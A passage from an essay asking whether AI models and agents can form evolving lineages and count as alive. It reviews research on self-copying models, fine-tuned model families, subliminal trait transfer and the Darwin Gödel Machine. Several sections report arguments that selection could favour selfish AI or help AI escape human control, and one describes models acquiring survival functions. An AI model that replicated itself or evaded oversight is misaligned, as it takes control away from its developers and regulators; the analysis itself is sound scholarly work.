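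Identical copies may still behave differently, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and each copy may find different files on its machine. But if a copy passes on only the original weights, its offspring will not inherit these differences. Some copies may also survive longer because nobody happens to switch off their machines, a difference in fitness unrelated to the model itself.

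Besides its weights, an agent could pass on any written instructions, stored notes and software tools it has, all of which it could change before making a copy. If an agent recorded a better way of doing something and its copies inherited the note, the population would have heritable variation even if the weights never changed.

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) therefore proposes checking the whole system for five properties: the ability to make new copies, changes that persist from one copy to the next, a source of variation, selection pressures, and access to an outside environment. Rana and Singh sum up the issue in the question "Can this system become a lineage?" They also want developers to record how an agent's instructions, memory and tools descend from earlier versions. These records would provide much of the evidence needed to apply the evolutionary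 criterion.

### Evidence from several generations

One successful copy, or even a long chain of them, would not show that agents meet the criterion. Observers would have to find the following:

1. Some copies differ from their parents in something that they can pass on, such as their weights or stored instructions.
2. The difference persists in the copies' own descendants, even on different machines. Otherwise the machines might be causing it.
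3. Copies with the difference leave more descendants that can themselves reproduce, and the difference helps cause this. Researchers could check by adding the change to an unaltered agent in a sealed test environment.
4. Later changes build on earlier ones. Lewontin's conditions don't require this, but it would show that the population can accumulate adaptations.

Hintze observed the first three in very small language models confined to a sandbox, an isolated environment without network access. Each model learned to write out a text, its genome, which contained the program for training the next model. Errors in writing the text were the mutations.

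Nearly all errors in the working code were fatal, so Hintze added comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. In one model's comments, the word "ever" became "evs." All 20 of its offspring inherited the misspelling, and one of those offspring passed it to all 20 of its own.

To test selection, Hintze started with a model that made an exact copy of its genome only about 5.5% of the time. In each generation, up to 100 models each got the same amount of computation. Those that needed less of it to train could produce more offspring, and those that copied accurately had more offspring that worked. After 16 generations, the average rate of exact copying had risen to 92%. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited the same two mutations, each of which had made copying more accurate.

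Another run showed why counting copies is not enough. Hintze favored parents that used fewer resources to replicate. A mutant that barely trained its model was chosen as the parent 99 times out of 100, but its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze also tried a method closer to how AI agents copy their weights. In this method, models wrote a program that copied their weights with small random changes, and selection favoured those that were better at a simple block-catching game. Their average success rose from 50% to at most 60% and then stalled. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out because harmful mutations accumulated faster than selection could remove them.

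Twelve of those populations survived because they stopped mutating. A mutation had disabled the instruction that altered the weights, so every later copy was exact. Models with this change took over because none of their offspring had fatal mutations. Selection had produced something like Boden's imaginary organism that never varies.

If life requires continuing mutation, these lineages stopped being alive even though their members went on reproducing. They could still be considered capable of evolving because, like von Neumann's machine, they would pass on any stray change. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that makes exact copies of itself is also capable of evolving. To exclude the lineages, the machine and the agent, the evolutionary criterion must require a source of heritable changes as well as a way to pass them on.

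## Whether learning is evolution, and how AI models descend from one another

Hintze's small models got better at copying themselves because useful errors built up over generations. Most AI models get their abilities from training, which repeatedly changes a single model. If training were a form of evolution, almost every neural network would come close to meeting the evolutionary criterion.

Learning changes an individual, while evolution changes a population through copying. A dog can learn to open a gate, but its puppies must learn the trick for themselves. If dogs with nimbler paws have more puppies, and the puppies inherit that nimbleness, most dogs may be able to open gates after some generations, even though no dog improved during its life.

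### How gradient descent changes a model

To train a neural network, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. In gradient descent, the standard method, a computer works out how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − α × slope

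The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose a toy network has one weight, x, and its loss is (x − 3)². At x = 0 the slope is −6, so with α = 0.1 the first step moves x to 0.6, and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. The next step moves x to 1.08. The same rule applies to each of the billions of weights in a large language model.

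Each step of this procedure overwrites a single set of weights, so there is no population, no copying and no differences in reproduction. Large training runs keep copies of the model on many chips, but they combine the corrections and give every copy the same new weights, so the copies have no lasting differences.

The Price equation leads to the same conclusion. If the network before a step is the only ancestor and the network after it is the only descendant, the selection term is zero, because there is no other ancestor whose success could differ. The whole change of 0.6 is therefore in the transmission term.

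### The equation that selection shares with Bayes' theorem

The case for calling learning a kind of evolution rests mostly on mathematics. Let x be a type's share of a large population, w its fitness and w̄ the average fitness. If selection is the only cause of change, the type's next share is

x′ = x × w / w̄

This is the replicator equation. Half of the 100 programs in the earlier example left three copies each and half left one, so selection alone would raise the first group's share from 0.5 to 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75.

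Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, has the same form. The old probability of a hypothesis replaces x, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true replaces w, and the average of that second probability over all the hypotheses replaces w̄. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be a kind that lands heads 90% of the time or a kind that does so 30% of the time. After it lands heads once, the probability that it is the first kind is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6, which is also 0.75. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed the match independently.

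Iacovacci stresses in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) that evolution matches Bayes' theorem exactly only without mutation. A hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, but a mutation can create a new type. Akyıldız found in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) that the equation with mutation included corresponds to a statistical operation other than Bayes' theorem alone, one that predicts how a hidden state will change between observations.

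A more basic problem is that the replicator equation describes anything that grows in proportion to its size, once the amounts are turned into shares. If two savings accounts hold equal sums and one triples while the other stays the same, the first account's share of the money rises from 0.5 to 0.75, though neither account has reproduced. Harper himself notes the equation needs no biological assumptions. Frank, in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012), thinks the analogy as developed so far offers "little more than a match of labels".

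Whether a learning system meets the evolutionary criterion depends on how it carries out the calculation. A program that applies Bayes' theorem can store one number for each hypothesis and raise or lower it without copying anything, just as a program can represent a growing colony of bacteria by doubling a stored number. Statisticians also use programs called particle filters, which approximate the same calculation by holding many candidate hypotheses in memory, duplicating the successful ones and deleting the others. If a particle filter also makes small heritable changes to the copies, it contains a population that evolves.

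### Mutations that follow the slope

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, found a closer link. They compared gradient descent with a procedure that changes a network at random:

1. Add a small random number to every weight.
2. If the loss does not rise, keep the change.
3. If the loss rises, keep the change with a probability that falls as the rise gets larger. Otherwise restore the old weights.
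4. Repeat.

"Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent" proves that when a neural network's weights evolve through very small mutations, they follow gradient descent plus random noise, and that averaging over many separate runs removes the noise. The match was still visible in simulations with larger mutations.

The toy network shows why this happens. Suppose mutations of +0.01 and −0.01 are equally likely at x = 0. The first lowers the loss, so the procedure always keeps it. The second raises the loss by about 0.06, and with one setting of the rule, the procedure keeps it 94% of the time. On average, x therefore rises by about 0.0003 per mutation, the same as a step of gradient descent with a very small learning rate.

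Gradient descent and natural selection are different processes, even though the proof shows that they move the weights along the same path on average. Selection tries random changes to the weights and usually rejects those that increase the loss. Gradient descent calculates the slope of the loss directly, so it never produces the inferior variants that selection would remove.

Even the random procedure hardly counts as evolution. Whitelam and colleagues point out that it needs only one network, not a population. Counting the old and new weights as competitors would give a population of only two, which shrinks to one at every step.

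Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, make the broadest claim, that learning and evolution follow mathematically equivalent principles. They mainly use learning theory to explain evolution. In some neural networks, units that are often active together develop stronger connections. Watson and colleagues argue that natural selection similarly strengthens the links between genes that it often favours together, which can make a lineage more likely to produce useful combinations of traits.

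They apply the same idea to ecosystems, where the relationships between species evolve. But they do not count ecosystems as units of selection, because that would require a population of ecosystems with heritable characteristics. By this standard, which seems right, a single network that learns is not a unit of selection either.

Neuroscientists have asked the same question about brains. Theories known as neural Darwinism propose that the developing brain forms many connections and keeps the useful ones. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* calls this process "not evolutionary in the strict sense", because it consists of one round of variation and selection. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* identifies replication as what is missing and discusses how patterns of brain activity might copy one another. If they do, a learning brain contains an evolving population of these patterns,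 but learning in general would still not be evolution.

### Training with populations of models

Some training methods do use many versions of a model. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used one for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The method has five steps:

1. Make 30 variants of the model by adding random noise to all its weights.
2. Score each variant on the task.
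3. Rescale the scores so that their average is zero.
4. Multiply each variant's noise by its score, average the results, and add a small multiple of this average to the original weights.
5. Discard the variants and start again.

They tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with about three billion weights, rose from 10% to 60.5%. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its answers, reached 32.5% at best.

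Despite the name "evolution strategies", this method isn't much like natural selection. No variant survives to leave offspring, because all 30 are combined into one update. A variant that scores below average counts negatively, so the next model moves away from it. An organism that fails to reproduce passes on no genes, but it doesn't push the next generation away from its traits. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the population of variants as a way to approximate a gradient.

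*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) shows the difference with an experiment that made 300 variants of partly trained models at each of several noise levels. With little noise, some variants beat the model they came from, but with a lot of noise almost none did. Yet training with the larger noise can still lead to better models. Natural selection could not work this way, because it needs a better variant to favour. The improvement probably comes from averaging, since even a set of bad variants can show which direction is less bad.

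*Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method much closer to biology. It combines the weights of several specialist models to create a varied population. It then repeatedly mixes the weights of different models, adds random changes and keeps the models that do best. The survivors pass on their weights, so this population meets Lewontin's conditions.

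### Fine-tuning as descent

Developers also create lineages without trying to imitate evolution. To adapt a model to a new task, they usually copy its weights and fine-tune the copy. The original still exists, and either model can become the parent of others. Although the fine-tuning is learning, the new model is an offspring because its weights started as a copy.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats gradient descent within one training run as development, comparable to the growth of an organism, and whole trained models as the things that may evolve. This division seems right, although a model's learning changes the weights that developers copy, while a dog's learning doesn't change the genes it passes on. The weights both carry out the model's functions and carry its hereditary information,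 as the RNA does in Joyce's RNA enzymes. Training therefore supplies the mutations in a family of models. These mutations are far from random, but the evolutionary criterion doesn't require randomness.

It does require later copies to inherit the changes. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tested this by building 25 small family trees. In the basic design, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.2-3B on maths problems and another on summarising. They then fine-tuned two further models from each, on translation or on turning data into text.

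Fine-tuning raises the probability that a model assigns to its training examples. If that change is heritable, a grandchild model should still assign a raised probability to the examples its parent was fine-tuned on, even after training on something else. This happened in 22 of 24 cases. However, the probability of new examples of the parent's task was raised in only 46% of cases. The grandchildren therefore reliably inherited a fit to particular examples, and the test gives little evidence that they also inherited a general skill.

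Ogawa and colleagues could reconstruct much of each family tree from these traces without looking at the weights. Their main method identified the correct parent of 74% of the models when it used the training examples, and 56% when it used new ones. Guessing would have been right about 17% of the time in most of the trees. When they compared weights instead, they recovered every link between parent and child but couldn't tell which of the two was the parent.

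Model weights can also vary in more than enough ways for unlimited heredity. A model with three billion weights would have 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions even if each weight could take only two values. Small changes to the weights are often harmless or useful, as the variants with little noise showed, while almost any change to a virus in ordinary machine code breaks it. In these two respects, fine-tuned models are a clearer case of a Darwinian population than computer viruses.

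### A census of model families

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studies descent using the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, where developers can name the model that theirs came from. One family, which starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. The IBM model has 18 direct descendants, only two of which have descendants of their own. Some other lines are nearly 40 generations long.

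Laufer and colleagues measured how similar two models were by comparing the words in their records. Members of a family were more alike than models picked at random, as expected if models inherit traits. But siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) were more alike than parent and child.

Random mutation would instead make siblings less like each other than like their parent. Suppose a parent has 100 traits, and ten of them change at random in each of its two children. Each child shares 90 traits with the parent, but the children share only about 81 with each other. Siblings can be more alike than parent and child only if they tend to change in the same ways.

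Many of the recorded changes go in consistent directions. About 15% of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent, and 84% of those changes fitted a single ordering, roughly from restrictive to permissive. The listed task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes fitted a single ordering of tasks. Descendants also listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong drift towards English only, and their documentation was about half as long.

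Laufer and colleagues call these records the models' "DNA", but they are mostly descriptive labels, which makes them a weak measure of heredity. A developer can change a model's licence without changing its weights, or change every weight without updating the description. Sibling models may also have similar records because the same software filled them in. About 30% of derived models have documentation that includes a phrase such as "automatically generated".

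The census is good evidence that large, branching families exist, and that developers modify models in similar ways. It can't show how fast the weights mutate or how faithfully descendants inherit those mutations. Laufer and colleagues suggest analysing the weights in future work. For now, Ogawa and colleagues' trees are better evidence of heredity, even though they contain far fewer models.

### Traits that pass between models without copied weights

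A model's weights can reveal its ancestry even when its record doesn't. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) multiply together the weight matrices within each block of a network, remove a component that unrelated networks also develop in training, and compare the rest across models. Models with a common ancestor score near 1 and unrelated models near 0. In one test, the method separated three relatives of LLaMA-2 from seven unrelated models of similar design.

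Thakur and Khoury's method also separates descent from imitation. In distillation, developers train a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. If the student starts from random weights, it may behave much like the teacher without inheriting any of its weights, and the method classifies the two as unrelated. A family tree based on behaviour, as in *LLM DNA* (2025), could place the student beside its teacher as if the student were a fine-tuned copy.

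Outputs can also pass on traits that they don't visibly contain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on these numbers, which contained no reference to cats. The student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

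The transfer is strongest between closely related models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) repeated the number experiment with many small models and compared the students with controls. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control did. Among these students, the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35 percentage points. When teacher and student had started from different random weights and been trained on their data in a different order, only 19% of students showed a stronger preference than every control, and their median rise was 0.8 points.

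Researchers disagree about what causes subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the signal depends partly on features peculiar to each model, which would explain why it is weaker between unrelated models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small addition to the weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights.

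This is a limited kind of inheritance. The student model gains a trait from its teacher, but the student already existed and keeps nearly everything else it had, so it is more like a bacterium that picks up a gene from a neighbour than a daughter cell. For the trait to pass down a line of models, each student would also have to be able to teach. Tang and colleagues found that the abilities to teach and to learn develop separately, and that some models were effective teachers but weak students.

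Such sideways transfer makes model families less clearly Darwinian, and so does merging, in which developers combine the weights of several models.

### Four artificial cases compared

Calling an AI system "a model" can make it unclear which of these processes is happening. A company that runs thousands of identical copies of a model is copying it without changing it.

Editing an agent's memory file is a form of learning, as training is. The edits become mutations only if copies of the agent inherit the file.

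| | Copying | Heredity | Variation | Selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deployed model with fixed weights | Yes, operators run identical copies | Yes, copies have the same weights | None in the weights | No, because there are no heritable differences to favour |
| Model in training | No, each step overwrites the weights | No, there are no offspring | Changes over time, but no population of variants | No, the slope determines each change |
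| Agent with a memory file | Only if someone or something duplicates the agent | Yes, if the copy receives the file | Yes, if copies then record different things | Only if those differences affect how many further copies there are |
| Family of fine-tuned models | Yes, developers copy the weights before training | Yes, descendants can keep changes made to their ancestors | Yes, developers train copies on different data | Yes, if differences in the weights affect how often developers copy a model |

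The evidence of selection in the fine-tuned family is much weaker than the evidence of heredity. *Task Ecologies* assumes that developers are more likely to copy a model if it performs well, and derives the rest of its evolutionary account from that assumption. Laufer and colleagues' records show that some models have far more descendants than others, but not why. Developers may prefer a model for its abilities, which depend on its weights, or for other reasons, such as its licence or its maker's reputation. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare descendant counts for models with different weights but the same maker, licence and release date.

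## Whether selection by people counts

Even if developers copy some models more often because of their weights, people still order the copies, plan most of the changes and decide which models to keep. This process can look more like engineering than evolution. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge’s Book* argues that there is no life without self-reproduction, and that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans until they replicate "completely without human intervention".

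### Maize, dogs and silkworms

Domesticated plants and animals are a good test of this objection, because people have controlled their breeding for thousands of years. Maize can barely spread its own seed. Its wild ancestor drops seeds one by one, but a maize cob holds hundreds of kernels inside a husk, and if it falls unharvested, the seedlings come up in a clump and crowd one another out. Domestic silkworm moths cannot fly, and their caterpillars rely on people to bring them mulberry leaves. Many bulldogs cannot give birth without surgery.

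All of these are clearly alive, so a living thing can need human help to reproduce. Silkworms are also a reason to reject Benner's reading of "self-sustaining", which excludes anything that depends on an intelligent keeper.

One could count silkworms as alive but not AI models because only silkworms have wild ancestors that evolved without people. This would make whether something is alive depend on its history, which was already hard to accept for the duplicate mule.

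Breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions. If dogs that bite are put down before they have puppies, inherited differences in temperament affect how many descendants each dog leaves. Boudry and Friederich recall that Darwin introduced natural selection by discussing breeding, including cases where people changed a breed unintentionally by favouring certain animals. Other species select too. Bees visit some flowers more than others, and flowers have evolved colours and scents that attract them.

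### Who does the copying

Silkworms and models still differ in what does the copying. A breeder decides which moths mate, but the moths produce the eggs, and the cells of each embryo copy their own DNA. When a developer duplicates a model, an operating system and a storage drive do all the copying, and they would copy a file of random numbers the same way.

Navel oranges are an intermediate case. They have no seeds, so growers cut a bud from one tree and graft it onto another. A grower starts every new tree, but the tree then grows from the bud's own cells.

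Viruses do less of their own copying than oranges, but their genes still direct the cell to make more viruses. Model weights contain no such instructions, unless the model is running as an agent that can copy files. The weights affect how many copies there are only because people like or dislike what the model does. This effect is real, much as a flower affects its own reproduction by attracting bees. A model therefore meets the weaker requirement that its structure determine what its copies are like and affect how often it is copied. It does not meet Joyce's stricter requirement, because the copying machinery does not evolve as part of the model's lineage.

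*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment showing that copying by an outside agent does not prevent evolution. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of two strains of a bacterium, one glowing red and the other green, so that each mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose the 30 yellowest communities, used samples of about 100 cells from each to start two new ones, and discarded the rest. After 35 rounds they still had yellow communities. When they chose communities at random instead, the faster-growing green strain took over every well.

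Selection among the communities worked even though they could not copy themselves and relied on the experimenters to do it. Rainey calls this kind of outside help scaffolding. He expects the two strains eventually to evolve ways of keeping each other in balance, so that communities would pass on their colour without help. Mathematical models support this prediction. But hardly anyone would call a yellow community an organism, although its cells are alive. The experiment is good evidence that things copied from outside can evolve, but much weaker evidence that they are alive.

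### Hendrycks and the minimal conditions

The recent dispute about AI began with a paper on risk, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023), which argued that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions. Developers will build many different agents for different purposes, which gives variation. New agents will resemble old ones, which Hendrycks calls retention. Agents that are more accurate or cheaper, for example, will spread further, which gives differences in fitness.

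He concluded that selection would favour selfish AI systems, meaning ones that spread at people's expense. Whether AI models are alive does not determine whether that prediction is right.

Retention is a looser idea than heredity. Hendrycks says that it doesn't require reproduction, and that even a model trained from scratch has it if developers reuse an earlier model's design or training data. He finds the same three conditions in car designs, legal systems and musical genres. Conditions this broad suit his argument, but they would define life poorly. When a company trains a new model from scratch on an old design, it copies only the design. Only a model that starts from another's weights counts as its offspring here.

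Hendrycks also considers whether selection by people is a different process from natural selection. He argues that developers have less choice than they seem to, because a company that picks a safer but less capable model may lose customers to its rivals. On this view, he writes, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

### Boudry and Friederich's reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they place it far from the clear cases of Darwinian evolution. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do, so variation is directed and can be large. Companies borrow from their rivals, so traits pass between lineages. Most importantly, people control reproduction, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

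They accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through. He starts with a minimal definition of natural selection that covers dog breeding, but his prediction that AI will be selfish depends on blind selection, which nobody directs. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient and some fighting dogs vicious, so the result depends on what they want.

This is a convincing reply to Hendrycks's prediction, but the same features would not show that AI models are lifeless, because some genetically engineered maize has all of them and is still alive. Engineers deliberately gave it a gene from an unrelated species, a soil bacterium, so that the plant makes its own insecticide. Seed companies and farmers control its reproduction.

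A critic could answer that only a few of this maize's genes were designed, while tens of thousands evolved without a designer. The difference in history is large, but, as with Venter's bacterium, the origin of the genes does not affect whether the population can evolve. Boudry and Friederich are not trying to define life, and they call the question of whether breeding is a kind of natural selection "a merely verbal dispute".

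### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the standards of success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. Tierra, where Ray set no goal, is a contained example of the ecosystem scenario.

Müller and his colleagues warn that AI is moving towards the ecosystem scenario, and the comparison with farm animals does not reassure them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they argue that breeders chose traits that did not affect their control over the animals, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* also reports their suggestion that a language model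 could identify the functions it needs to survive and then find code for them, much as bacteria pick up useful genes from other lineages.

They also point to models that anyone can download and modify. They think that with so many people copying and choosing, the process looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by many people is still breeding, just as it was when countless medieval farmers, each with their own preferences, produced the old crop varieties without any central plan.

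He is right about crops, but people can also select for traits that none of them wants. Barnyard grass, a weed of rice fields, came to look like rice because farmers pulled up the plants they could tell apart from it. The farmers caused this selection without breeding the weed. There is therefore no sharp line between breeding and ecosystem selection, and a lineage of AI models could fall somewhere in between. But the weed is no more alive than the rice, so a model's place on this scale does not determine whether it is alive.

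### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The two sides classify the same system differently. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing collection of AI agents that write software, including new versions of themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. This version uses tests instead of a proof.

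Each agent consists of Python code that directs a language model. The run begins with one simple agent, which can execute commands and edit files, and then repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some.
2. The parent studies records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes the feature into its code, which produces a new agent.
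4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. It discards any agent that no longer runs or can no longer edit code, and adds the others to the archive.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. Its ancestors had gained finer editing tools and the ability to try a problem several times before choosing an answer. Two changes in its ancestry had lowered the score, as a harmful mutation did on the way to EQU in Avida. When the researchers always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent, the best score was only 39.7%.

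The agents inherit the code, while the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout. To find out whether the code was responsible for the improvement, Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The original agent then solved 19% of the tasks, and its best descendant solved 59.5%. A second run used Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, with o3-mini as the model during testing. The score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%, but the gain shrank to about one percentage point when either Claude model replaced o3-mini. Those agents had apparently adapted mostly to o3-mini.

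Boudry quotes Müller and his colleagues as saying that such techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem, because the agents improve the ability they use to make new agents. He classes the system as breeding because the researchers chose the tests and scores on them largely determine which agents have offspring.

Boudry is right about selection, since Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the agents cannot alter the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive. But Müller and his colleagues have identified a difference from ordinary breeding, in which animals do not design their offspring. Testing whether an agent can edit code also reflects more than human preference. An agent that cannot do so could not produce a successor in any environment, so discarding it is like recognising that an animal is sterile.

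| | Source of changes | What does the copying | What selects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maize | Mutation, crossing and sometimes engineering | The plant's cells | Farmers and breeders, as well as pests and weather |
| Family of fine-tuned models | Training on data that people choose | Computers, when people tell them to | Developers and users |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents that rewrite their code | The surrounding system | Tests that researchers chose |
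| Tierra | Random errors and sloppy parasites | The programs' own instructions | Limited memory and processor time |

The agents' code varies, descendants inherit the changes, and some changes affect how many offspring an agent has. The code can also vary almost without limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore meets the evolutionary criterion in its weaker form, although 80 agents make a very small population. It fails Joyce's requirement because the unchanging language model, which Joyce would call "information for free", writes every new feature.

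Other systems go further in some respects. In Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, which *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions, agents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by its whole branch of descendants, a measure closer to how biologists understand fitness. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is further from life. It uses language models to alter programs and keeps those that score well on a user-written test, but the programs are solutions to a problem and take no part in making their successors.

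### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry published a short commentary on *Evolvable AI* in the same journal, arguing that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had overstated how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Müller and colleagues replied on July 2 that even breeding can go wrong, because people can judge a very complex system only by its outward behaviour, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that breeders had always worked this way, choosing dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

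Both points are reasonable, but they are about safety. A breeder who misjudges a dog has still bred it.

Another of Boudry's arguments does affect the evolutionary criterion. He says a deployed language model has nothing at stake when it seems to deceive someone, because its future copying does not depend on whether the deception works. If the same were true of everything the model does, its behaviour would not affect its fitness. But in his earlier essay, Boudry says companies respond to deceptive behaviour by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases. If companies do this, behaviour affects which versions leave descendants. The earlier essay is more plausible, since companies have good reason to build on models that behave well.

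Rana and Singh, writing a week after the reply, found the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators to enforce. They want explicit thresholds. For instance, they say agents should not be able to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers should sign every variant and be able to revoke it. These prohibitions are clear, but they do not measure how much control over selection people have lost. The share of new copies that a person approved could be a useful measure for regulators, but farmed silkworms would score close to 100%, so a high score could not show that something is lifeless.

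### People and AI as one evolving unit

Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, asks whether people and AI could together become a single thing that evolves. Something similar happened when two kinds of microbe formed the partnership from which animal and plant cells descend. One of the microbes became the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy.

Rainey thinks the process could start with a simple rule that every child receives a device loaded with the contents of a parent's AI device, including whatever that device had learned from the parent. Person-device pairs would then vary, reproduce and pass on their shared characteristics, and selection could favour some pairs over others. He considers the objection that a hammer handed down from parent to child would do the same, and replies that AI can learn from its user and respond, so people and AI could come to depend on each other much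 faster.

A more practical difficulty is that human generations last decades, while companies replace software every few months. The rule would produce inheritance only if something learned from the parent survived all those updates and still affected the child's life.

Rainey and Michael Hochberg argued in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that growing dependence might lead to selection on people and AI as a unit. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey set out three routes. AI systems might reshape human evolution without reproducing, form their own lineages that partner with people, or pass from parent to child as part of human development.

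He thinks that today's large language models broadly fit the non-reproducing route, which he calls "persistence without descent", because developers keep retraining and updating them. This describes a service that a company updates in place fairly well, but it is less accurate for models that anyone can download and fine-tune, because those form branching families.

Rainey also suggests that businesses could begin to reproduce. If a company stored its routines and knowledge in an AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit new staff, and the new company would resemble the old one. Competition could then favour the companies that produced the most offspring.

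A combined unit of this kind would contain living people from the start, so its evolution would not show that the AI was alive on its own. The AI might be no more alive than a snail's shell, or it might be more like a mitochondrion, which has its own DNA and divides but cannot survive outside the cell. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, because evolutionary theory does not guarantee that the partner who began the merger will stay in control.

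## Whether being alive in this sense gives a machine moral standing

If an evolving program is alive, then deleting it ends a life, which raises the question of whether doing so wrongs the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* explains that a thing has moral standing if it matters morally for its own sake, and so can be wronged. Few people think that smashing a laptop wrongs the laptop, though it may wrong the owner.

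Biocentrism is the view that every living thing has moral standing, including those that feel nothing, such as trees and bacteria. In 1978 the American philosopher Kenneth Goodpaster argued for it by pointing to plants' "obvious tendencies to maintain and heal themselves". Taylor built an ethical theory around it in *The Ethics of Respect for Nature* (1981), and his 1986 book describes each organism as a goal-directed "centre of life" that pursues its own good in its own way.

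A tree can't care what happens to it, so biocentrists distinguish taking an interest in something from having an interest in it. Quitting may be in a smoker's interest even if the smoker doesn't want to quit. Biocentrists say that water is in a tree's interest in the same way. Critics reply that this is a metaphor, or that people are projecting their own wishes onto the tree. To answer them, biocentrists need a fact about the tree that determines what is good for it, and many have looked for that fact in evolution.

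### From natural selection to a good of one's own

The argument has three steps:

1. Natural selection gives the parts of an organism functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts today because pumping helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and thumping isn't.
2. Functions give the organism ends, and these determine what is good for it. Whatever helps it achieve its ends is good for it, and whatever hinders it is bad for it.
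3. Anything that has a good of its own has moral standing.

The philosopher John Basl worked out the first two steps most carefully, in a 2019 book that builds the best case for biocentrism he can find and then rejects it. Moosavi's *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests* quotes his definition, under which an organism without sentience has something as an end if and only if there was selection for it, at the level of individual organisms, in the ancestral population. An individual maple has the end of growing leaves because trees in its ancestral population left more offspring when they grew leaves.

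### A digital organism and a bred model

The first two steps apply easily to Tierra. Programs with a working copying loop left more copies than programs without one, so the loop's function is to copy, and copying is one of the program's ends. When a hyper-parasite captures a parasite's processor, the parasite can no longer reproduce. By Basl's definition this is bad for the parasite, just as a sterilising infection is bad for an animal.

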